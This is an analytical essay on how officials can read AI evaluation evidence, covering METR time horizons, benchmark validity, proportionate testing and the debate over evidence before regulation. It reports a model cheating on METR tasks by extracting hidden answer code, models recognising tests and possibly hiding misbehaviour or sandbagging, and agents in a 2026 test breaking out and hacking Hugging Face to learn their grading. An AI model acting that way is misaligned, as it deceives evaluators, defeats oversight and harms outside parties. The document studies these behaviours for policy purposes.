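METR's best-known figure, the time horizon, is easy to put in a briefing but also to misread. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has an AI model attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon as the shorter length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

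For a task that takes people time $t$, the curve gives a success probability of

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for 80% gives $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, the formula in METR (2026). With invented values, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours if $\beta$ were 1, and only one hour if $\beta$ were 0.5. The two horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent check on the 50% one.

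The choice between the 50% and 80% standards changes the message a lot. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. Two weeks later, Bengio and colleagues wrote in their list of key developments that AI agents could "reliably" complete some coding tasks of about half an hour. The two statements are compatible, probably because "reliably" means something like the 80% standard, but an official who read both could easily think one was wrong.

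METR put GPT-5's horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success varied from task to task. Of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The hours measure how long the work takes people, and AI usually finishes it several times faster. The people METR timed were competent but new to each project, so an experienced employee might need much less time. The horizon can also be far shorter in other fields. For tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, METR found it was 40 to 100 times shorter.

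In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The result is good evidence that the model can handle long software tasks, but it does little to show whether the model's horizon is nearer 16 hours or 50.

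GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
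| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement, but it still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the outside evaluator's conclusion depends partly on the developer's own evidence.

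### What a one-line briefing would drop

A hurried adviser might summarise the Mythos Preview result as "AI can now do two days of a person's work on its own". That sentence omits the 50% success rate, the restriction to software tasks, the wide interval around the estimate, and the fact that the skilled people METR timed were new to each project. A minister who believed it might cut staff in a benefits office, where the work depends on knowledge of individual cases and a wrong decision can leave someone without money. METR's result does not support those cuts. Even in software, some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR has too few test tasks to measure a time horizon at that success rate.

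The GPT-5.6 Sol result could distort a decision in the other direction. If the briefing gave only the standard figure, 11.3 hours, the model would look weaker than Mythos Preview, and an official might ask for fewer safeguards even though the two models' intervals overlap heavily. Suppose a government imposed conditions on the release of any model with a horizon above 40 hours. Whether the conditions applied to GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on a scoring convention that METR chose for research. The model would fall below the threshold if METR counted cheating as failure, and above it under either of the other two methods.

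Comparisons over time have a similar problem. METR (2026) reported that when it changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models had not changed. An official who compared an old briefing with a new one would overestimate how much AI had improved.

An accurate briefing need not be much longer. For Mythos Preview, it could read: "On self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer 16 hours, the model probably succeeds at least half the time, but the test cannot measure much beyond 16 hours." For GPT-5.6 Sol, a useful briefing would give no time horizon: "METR could not measure this model reliably. It judges, partly from OpenAI's own scores, that the model is not far ahead of its rivals."

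### Three questions for checking a claim

Officials who lack the expertise to rerun a test can still check whether it supports the claim they are given. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), suggests asking what exactly is being claimed, what the test measured, and whether the two match. According to the brief, claims about abstract qualities such as intelligence need much more evidence than claims about things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic.

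Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with PhDs score only 65%. Some developers have cited high scores as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues compare three claims that someone might base on the same score:

- The model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The score mostly supports this.
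- The model can answer specialised questions across the sciences. This needs more evidence, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering, and has no open-ended questions.
- The model can reason in general. The score largely fails to support this, because nobody has shown that success on GPQA carries over to, say, logical puzzles or philosophy.

To judge the match, they ask about five kinds of validity. A test should cover the relevant cases (content validity), agree with an accepted standard (criterion validity) and measure the quality it is meant to measure (construct validity). Its results should also hold in other settings (external validity), and its users should consider the effects of relying on it (consequential validity). They acknowledge that their ratings of GPQA are subjective, so another expert could rate it differently.

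Applying the questions to "two days of a person's work" quickly shows the gap between the claim, which covers work in general, and METR's tests, which covered software tasks. The questions help less when a system card gives too little detail to answer the second one. Salaudeen and colleagues would therefore require developers to state which claims their tests support, and why, before deploying AI in critical areas such as healthcare. This would take developers little effort, since anyone who has chosen a test for good reasons can write those reasons down.

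### Why test recognition weakens reassuring results

The HAI brief mostly concerns claims that overstate a model's abilities. Safety officials also have to worry about claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability or tendency. Such a claim can be much weaker if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous, that a test exposes 90% of dangerous models, and that safe models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models learn to recognise the test and it exposes only 20% of them, the pass certificate would look the same, but a model that passes would have about an 8% chance of being dangerous, little better than the 10% before the test.

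Researchers can measure, to some extent, whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that found internal signs of this recognition in about 26% of problems from a common coding benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real Claude.ai conversations. These figures do not measure how often recognition changed the model's behaviour. For that, evaluators would have to compare its behaviour on the same task when it recognises a test and when the task looks like ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes this comparison and argues that safety claims should be narrower where its behaviour differs.

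A bad result loses less of its value than a good one, although an artificial scenario can provoke behaviour that ordinary use would not. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An official who sees the number of incidents fall therefore needs to know whether the evaluators could tell if the model was behaving better or just hiding its misbehaviour better. METR thinks ordinary tests before release cannot distinguish the two, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

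### How much testing a risk warrants

More thorough tests give better evidence but cost more and intrude further on the developer. EU law requires regulators to act proportionately. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) try to work out what this means for model tests. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. Several others work for organisations that build or run evaluations, and so have an interest in how much testing regulators require.

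The legal principle has three parts. A required test must be suitable, which here means giving enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues look for tests that are realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. The test must also be necessary, so a regulator may not demand it if a less burdensome one would be equally informative. Finally, it must be balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its value. That balance depends on the risk, the regulator's confidence in its estimate of the risk, and the size of the company.

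Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. Their example is the risk that a criminal uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval, which points the model to the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but success with it is only a weak sign of danger. The regulator could then require BountyBench, which is closer to the work of security experts, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws but appears to be the most expensive of the three. Testing continues until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate, which they see as the way to reconcile proportionality with the precautionary principle.

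This is a sensible way to spend a limited testing budget, but it depends heavily on the cheap test. If a model recognises the test and performs below its ability, the regulator may stop testing when it should continue. Simple tests are probably the easiest to recognise. Regulators could reduce this danger by giving a more demanding test to a random sample of the models that fail the cheap one.

The approach also has no units for measuring information or effectiveness. Nobody has established how much information makes a test suitable, or when two tests are equally effective, and Mougan and colleagues list both as open research problems. Until researchers solve them, the regulator will have to decide most cases by judgement, and a company that objects to a costly test will have many grounds for disputing the decision.

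### What officials do with research

There is little direct evidence on how officials use AI research. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to send emails about AI policy to more than 7,300 US state legislators, varying the content at random. Emails built around a story engaged legislators about as well as emails built around expert information. The experiment measured actions such as clicking on links, which are weak evidence of how a legislator would vote on a bill.

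*How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues, describes two experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Officials were willing to pay for research findings and valued studies with larger samples more. Telling mayors that reminder letters increase tax payments made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send them. This is encouraging, but reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, unlike most limits on AI.

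Officials can interpret evidence less accurately when the subject is political. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard, Julian Christensen and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians figures on the performance of public and private service providers. The politicians tended to misread figures that conflicted with their views on privatisation, and more evidence made the bias stronger. A longer AI briefing could likewise strengthen the bias of a minister who already has firm views on regulation.

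In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found, using results from development programmes, that policymakers gave too little weight to how precise an estimate was and changed their minds more in response to good news than bad. If this carries over to AI, printing "8.5 to 55 hours" beside "16 hours" may not be enough, and advisers should explain what the minister would do differently at each end of the range. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving officials the same result with and without that explanation and asking them to choose a policy.

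## The view that binding limits should wait for strong evidence

Some researchers, legislators and investors think governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they restrict what AI developers may build or release. Most of them want governments to do something in the meantime, but they disagree about how much governments may require of developers. Most are also vague about what evidence would be strong enough to justify restrictions.

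### The case for waiting

A rule aimed at the wrong risk can do harm without protecting anyone. Suppose the hardest part of making a biological weapon is obtaining and handling the materials, but a legislature restricts what AI models may explain about biology. Attackers would be about as far from a weapon as before, students and doctors would lose a useful tool, and the legislature might think it had dealt with the problem.

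Rules can also burden people who did nothing wrong. Much of this argument comes from the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm from their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, objects that a developer who had tested a model properly could be liable after someone else modified it. Developers cannot recall published weights, so their safest response would be to stop publishing them. Universities and small companies that build on free models would then lose them.

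Large firms can absorb the cost of rules more easily than small ones. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that a patchwork of state laws makes it harder for start-ups to compete with rich platforms. They write for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups. The argument is weaker against SB 1047, whose disclosure duties applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train.

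A bad rule can also be hard to repeal. Once a regulator has hired inspectors and large firms have paid to comply, both have reasons to keep the rule, and the firms may even like it because it keeps competitors out.

Finally, AI may be involved in a harm without making it more likely. If an attacker can find the same instructions with a search engine, restricting the model would not prevent the attack. People who hold this view therefore emphasize marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already pose.

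### Two statements by academics

The best-known statement of this view is in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by seventeen academics (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard", but they defined neither phrase. "Highly committal" most naturally describes measures that are hard to reverse, such as bans and conditions on release.

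They expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future, and wanted an early warning system that would combine laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They also wanted research on the marginal risk of each threat, better defences, and a "blueprint" that matches possible developments, such as a new capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. They thought transparency requirements would help, but listed what developers should disclose, and to whom, as questions for further study.

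In July 2025 the same 17 people and three others published a sequel in the journal *Science*. Bommasani explained its aim in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025): policy should speed up the production of evidence so that governments are not "paralyzed" by the lack of it. The group recommends that governments:

- give developers incentives to test models before release, with trusted outsiders, and to publish the conditions of the tests, such as who paid the evaluators and whether they could report bad results;
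- require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials;
- monitor harm after release, for instance through a database of incidents like the one that the US cybersecurity agency runs;
- protect outside researchers who test models in good faith;
- strengthen defences that already have good evidence behind them;
- help scientists reach consensus, including on what they do not know.

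To learn whether someone can bypass a model's safeguards, a researcher has to try, and this usually breaches the developer's terms of service. The researcher could lose access to the model or face legal action. The proposed "safe harbor" would protect researchers from liability if they follow agreed rules and report flaws responsibly.

Monitoring is less developed. The group admits that nobody has settled which companies must report an incident, what counts as one, or who should be told.

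The recommendation on defences is the easiest to justify while evidence is thin. Making software harder to attack would reduce ordinary hacking even if AI turned out not to increase the threat. Checks by companies that sell biological materials would also stop some attackers who never used a chatbot.

In ten months, the group went from studying disclosure to requiring it, and it now acknowledges that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. The sentence about highly committal policy does not reappear. But the group did not replace it with another standard for bans or conditions on release, so a government considering either gets little guidance on how much evidence it needs.

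### Harder versions

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed SB 1047 partly for lack of evidence. In a letter to the bill's sponsor on 7 August 2024, she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, and that the bill relied on standards and evaluations that did not exist yet (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight days later, she and seven other California Democrats sent Newsom an open letter. According to Roll Call, they complained that the bill focused on extreme misuse and "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring "demonstrable" risks such as misinformation and deepfakes.

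Lofgren supported some parts of the bill, including its protections for whistleblowers. But a legislature that acts only on demonstrable harms has little use for the early warning that Bommasani and colleagues wanted as soon as possible.

Her evidence also supports less than her letter suggests. For the sentence about weapons, she cites *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which examined seven studies of how people might misuse models with public weights and found six of them incomplete as evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues warned that this did not make the studies wrong, and they left scenarios of AI takeover out of their analysis. One of the six studies was about disinformation, which the open letter lists among the demonstrable risks.

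In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only after they understand AI's marginal risk compared with existing computer systems. He points to past false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models have been in use for years with, in his view, minimal effect on the threats people face. He also saw no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 US presidential election.

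Casado uses "marginal risk" to mean a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy, while Kapoor and colleagues use the term in its usual sense. If AI tripled voice-cloning fraud, the marginal risk would be large by their definition, but Casado could classify it as ordinary fraud that existing law covers. His position is also circular in effect, because a new duty to disclose test results departs from existing regulation and so would have to wait for an understanding of marginal risk that the disclosures might have provided.

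His firm, a16z, does want governments to enforce existing laws. The firm's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* argues that criminal, consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to people who use AI to break them, and that enforcement agencies should have the resources they need.

The strictest version of this view appears in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition led by a technology trade association. It dismisses the harms the bill covers as "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet misused a foundation model to cause mass casualties, a standard that only a disaster could meet. Newsom himself rejected that standard. According to the newsletter Transformer, he said the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

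### A marginal-risk assessment, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six-step framework from computer security. In February 2024, they applied it to several threats, including automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses a model with public weights to find flaws in software.

1. *Identify the threat.* The attackers could be individual hackers, small groups or states. These differ enormously in skill and money, so a full assessment would treat each separately, but this one covers them together.

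2. *Describe the risk without open models.* Attackers already have an advantage, because they need only one working flaw while defenders have to guard against all of them. They have long used automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. The assessment has no figure for how many flaws attackers find this way, so it lacks a numerical baseline.

3. *Describe the existing defences.* Defenders can run the same tools first and repair what they find. They also build several layers of protection, and some companies pay outsiders who report flaws. The missing number here is how often defenders repair a flaw before an attacker exploits it.

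4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for the purpose, but it was unclear whether these used open models. Such evidence is hard to collect, because a developer cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. Closed models are easier to monitor, but security staff and criminals ask them for much the same thing.

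5. *Ask how easily society could defend itself.* Language models had already helped a popular fuzzing tool test more code, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers have. Nobody had measured how many hospitals or small companies would actually adopt such tools.

6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The assessment assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. It also assumes that better models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

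Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time, which was reasonable given what they knew. However, in the fourth step they found no known cases in an area where cases are hard to detect, and in the sixth they assumed that the development that would matter most would not happen. A government could use their result to reject a ban on open models in early 2024, but not to predict what the models of 2026 would do.

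The framework can also support action. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to non-consensual sexualised images of real people and found a considerable marginal risk. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but users can tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and people with no expertise can then use the tuned model. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Kapoor and colleagues instead recommend cracking down on models tailored for this purpose and on the distribution of the images.

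They acknowledge that the framework does not weigh the risk of publishing a model against the benefits and cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### Objections and replies

Researchers measure marginal risk in the models they test, but a law will mostly apply to later ones. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that any forecast of future marginal risk will be partly speculative, so someone who rejects speculation can always ask for more evidence. A defender of the framework can reply that its sixth step calls for forecasts and that researchers can repeat the assessment for each new model. Repeating the assessment works fairly well for closed models, which the developer can withdraw, but badly for open ones, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

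The choice of baseline causes a different problem. *Marginal risk* can mean the risk that one model adds when its rivals are already available, and *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. In an invented example, attackers succeed ten times a year with search engines alone and 30 times a year with the help of any one of five similar models. If one developer withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another and still succeed 30 times a year. Each developer could truthfully claim that its model adds no risk, although the five together add 20 successful attacks a year. The baseline should match the decision, so a regulator whose rule will cover all five models should compare them with search engines.

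Critics also complain that people who ask for more evidence rarely say how much would be enough. Casper and colleagues find the milestones in the 2024 statement "unworkably vague", and argue that existing work already arguably meets some of them. For example, a large database of AI risks existed before Bommasani and colleagues called for a taxonomy of risks. Transformer is more sympathetic and sees the blueprint as a kind of if-then commitment, but argues that anyone serious about evidence should name concrete triggers for action. That demand is reasonable, because even a rough trigger would let others check whether it had been met.

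The last objection is that some of the people calling for more evidence have ties to industry. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 signatories in 2024 had industry ties that the statement did not disclose. They included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of companies such as Databricks and Together AI. In October 2024 the group added a note that several members had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Casper and colleagues compare such calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics. The 2025 paper lists its authors' interests by name, including part-time work for Meta and consulting for Nvidia, which lets readers take these conflicts of interest into account but does not remove them. The ties do not refute the argument, and the proposal to make companies disclose their safety practices would be an odd one to make on behalf of companies that score poorly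 on transparency.

### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet during a test. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan partly changed their minds in response, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). Both had worked on the 2024 assessment of open models, and Narayanan had signed both academic statements.

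They now think it plausible that better agents will upset the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity, which the 2024 assessment assumed would hold. They are not certain, but they think there is enough evidence to justify urgent action, because agents "might soon" make widespread attacks possible. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. The admission about precautions matters for policy because waiting is much safer when companies take precautions voluntarily.

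Their remedies remain fairly moderate. They want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how AI companies govern themselves and more investment in controlling agents. They still reject the idea that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, and prefer to deal with specific risks one at a time. But "might soon" is a forecast, and would probably not meet Casado's test for new rules.

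The incident gives some support to the claim that existing law is adequate. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Officials evidently did not need a new AI law to start investigating. It is less clear whether they can establish liability, and an investigation that starts after a break-in is too late to protect the first victim.

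Critics have also renewed the worry that rules will target the wrong problems. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* makes a similar complaint about proposals for audits and a legal duty of care. OpenAI had disabled safety systems for the test, and the newsletter argues that the proposals would not address how companies isolate the models they are testing. Audits should therefore check that isolation, but the objection does not justify having no audits.

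Some developers now accept more regulation than the academics proposed. In 2025 the academics wanted governments to encourage outside testing. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since backed mandatory independent verification, which is part of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. AI Central suspects that large developers like such rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. But the blogger thezvi, a critic of SB 1047's opponents, writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the FRONTIER Act's full licensing scheme would cover only companies with very large revenues and AI spending. He describes one early analysis that condemned the bill anyway, because a regulator could later change the thresholds. Congress could address much of that concern by fixing the thresholds in the law and requiring its own approval for any change.

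## The view that thin evidence is a reason to require information

Casper and colleagues argue that if governments know too little about AI risks, they should make developers provide more information, and that they don't have to prove any particular risk first. They accept that ignorance can justify delaying a ban, but object to using it to delay reporting duties, because those duties would reduce it.

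This puts them closer to Bommasani's group than their criticism of it suggests, because that group has recommended mandatory disclosure since 2025. They disagree much more with Casado, who would delay even a disclosure requirement. Some people who dislike heavy regulation also support disclosure. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

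### Why the available evidence is skewed

Developers choose what to publish about their own products. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot for searching the web. It occasionally threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them. Other developers could have learned from such a report, but it would have been bad publicity for Microsoft.

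Researchers also study what they can measure. Testers can easily notice when a model insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop. The model may still describe members of that group in subtly different language, which is much harder to detect.

There is no record of a harm that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and NASA neglected safety warnings partly because of those successes.

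Research can also miss harms because of who does it. Western researchers who test models for unfairness tend to look at race and gender. In India, caste, religion and 22 official languages also divide people, so a model could pass a Western test and still treat many Indians unfairly.

Finally, much of the money comes from industry. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty had at some point worked for big technology companies or received funding from them. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because they count a single old grant the same as a salary.

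Other biases could make the risks look larger than they are. A researcher who builds a scenario to provoke misbehaviour has a more publishable result if the model misbehaves. Hiscott also mentions a cynical theory that AI executives exaggerate risks so that regulators will depend on them for advice. The biases therefore show that officials have an incomplete picture, but not that the risks are larger than they appear. Casper and colleagues need to show only that the picture is incomplete, because they want governments to collect information rather than assume the worst.

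### Why a reporting duty needs less proof than a ban

Casper and colleagues use food to explain the difference between substantive regulation, such as banning an ingredient, and process regulation, such as requiring a nutrition label. A mistaken ban takes a harmless product away from everyone who wanted it, while an unnecessary label costs the manufacturer very little.

People who hold this view apply it to rules that cover only models above a certain cost or amount of computing power. Critics rightly say that both are poor proxies for danger. This is a serious problem if the rule forbids companies from releasing such models, but if it only requires companies to register them, the worst result is that some do unnecessary paperwork.

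A small calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose a restriction costs society 10 units and prevents a harm of 100 units if a model is dangerous. If the chance of danger is 5%, the restriction prevents an expected harm of only 5 units, so the government shouldn't impose it. Now suppose a report would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. The government could then restrict the model only when it needed to, and would gain 90 units in 5% of cases, or 4.5 units on average. More generally, if the government would not restrict the model without the report, the report is worth

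$$V = p \, r \, (H - C)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model is dangerous, $r$ is the share of dangerous models that reports expose, $H$ is the harm and $C$ is the cost of the restriction. (This assumes that reports never raise false alarms.) The duty is worthwhile if it costs less than $V$.

The report would have no value if the government already knew whether the model was dangerous, so not knowing is a reason to require it. A reporting duty can also help developers. If the chance of danger were 20% and there were no report, the government would restrict the model, whereas a good report would let safe models avoid the restriction. But even a light duty is a waste if officials can't understand the reports or have no power to act on them.

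Casper and colleagues defend the burden of reporting less carefully, calling the extra paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the long list of large-scale risks from AI. A sceptic can reply that people dispute the probability of those risks, and that with $p$ at 0.1% the report in the example would be worth only 0.09 units. It would be better to show that the burden is small in absolute terms, but there is little evidence on this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes reports on models that developers use in-house but leaves out the staff, time and money the reports would require. It does suggest that developers could save effort by publishing redacted versions of confidential reports they already have to write.

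Some process rules are also expensive, especially independent risk assessments that a company must wait for before a release.

### Fifteen objectives and seven jurisdictions

Casper and colleagues list 15 things governments could do before they know which risks are real:

- *Institutions.* Set up a government institute to research risks and evaluate AI systems.
- *Documentation.* Require developers to register frontier models and document their intended uses, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security measures, use of computing power, and shutdown procedures.
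- *Accountability.* Make these documents available to the authorities in full and to the public with redactions, and let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers.
- *Risk practices.* Require labels on AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, and make developers report serious incidents.

They describe all 15 as process regulation, but labelling fits that description badly because it changes the product itself. The most unusual idea is the court comparison, which would let a judge see that a defendant had not tested for a danger when most developers had.

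In February 2025 they scored seven jurisdictions on these objectives. The table shows their totals alongside the position in late 2026, particularly on incident reporting. The later information on five of the jurisdictions comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which surveys laws and guidance up to 30 July 2026 but leaves out the United States and China.

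| Jurisdiction | Met / partly met / unmet, February 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 9 / 5 / 1 | Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents or face fines |
| China | 3 / 7 / 5 (one of the 7 only proposed) | Outside the survey |
| South Korea | 3 / 5 / 7 | Binding duties on developers, but no channel for reporting serious incidents |
| Canada | 1 / 0 / 14 | No binding duty on developers to report serious incidents |
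| UK | 1 / 0 / 14 | Incident reporting by developers appears only in a non-binding template |
| US | 1 / 2 / 12 (both of the 2 only proposed) | California requires risk plans and incident reports; New York and Illinois have passed similar laws |
| Brazil | None enacted; a bill covered 6 at least partly | The bill is still not law |

The biggest change came from US states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It addresses at least five of the objectives: basic information about models, internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

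A written rule may still be impossible to enforce. Schwab and colleagues check whether a reporting duty specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due, and what happens if a company fails to send it. SB 53 covers all four. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

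The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to report incidents "without undue delay", but the law itself sets no fixed deadline. Most other places have no such duty. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers 24 countries and finds relatively stable arrangements for disclosure in ten and for incident reporting in only six.

### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

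Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence about AI with the campaigns of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies. Those campaigns were dishonest because the companies knew more than they admitted. Hiscott reports that British American Tobacco concealed evidence of smoking's dangers in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1963 the chief lawyer of its American subsidiary, Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. Exxon's own scientists projected global warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s onward.

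The companies and their allies delayed action by demanding a degree of proof that nobody could supply. A doctor told Congress in a 1965 hearing on tobacco that "we should take no action" without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Every study leaves some question open, so a company can always fund research on that question and ask legislators to wait for the answer. S. J. Green, who ran research at BAT and helped organise its campaign, later split with the company and called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

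Casper and colleagues print the 1965 and 1990 statements beside one from Lofgren and her colleagues about SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. The striking resemblance proves little, because an honest person would say much the same when the evidence really was thin. It matters more whether the people asking for evidence are hiding evidence they already have.

AI developers could withhold evidence of harm, as tobacco companies did, because they run most of the tests on their unreleased models. Hiscott cites reports that Meta may have gamed a benchmark by submitting a specially tuned version of a model instead of the one it released. But leading AI developers warn the public about their products, which tobacco companies did not. No developer can have a secret record of victims of loss of control, because there have been none. Much of the dispute over AI is also about forecasts,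 whereas tobacco companies disputed measurements of harm to existing smokers.

The comparison therefore gives good reason to make developers hand over their test results, but little reason to assume that those results are bad. If BAT had been required to hand over its research in the 1960s, legislators would have known what the company knew.

### Compliance costs and the path to heavier rules

Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint that their objectives would burden developers by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, such as risk assessments and staged releases. This response slightly weakens their case, since a law adds less information if companies would have produced it anyway. The law matters most when a company gets an embarrassing result and would rather break its promise.

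SB 53 spares smaller companies by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company at that threshold could afford to comply, but it could also afford the maximum penalty for one violation, which is 0.2% of its annual revenue.

Developers also worry that reports will lead to stricter rules or liability. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. They are right when the reports are accurate and comparable. But the developer that searches hardest for problems will probably report the most, and its honesty may make it look like the most dangerous company. Legislators therefore need to know how thoroughly each company searched.

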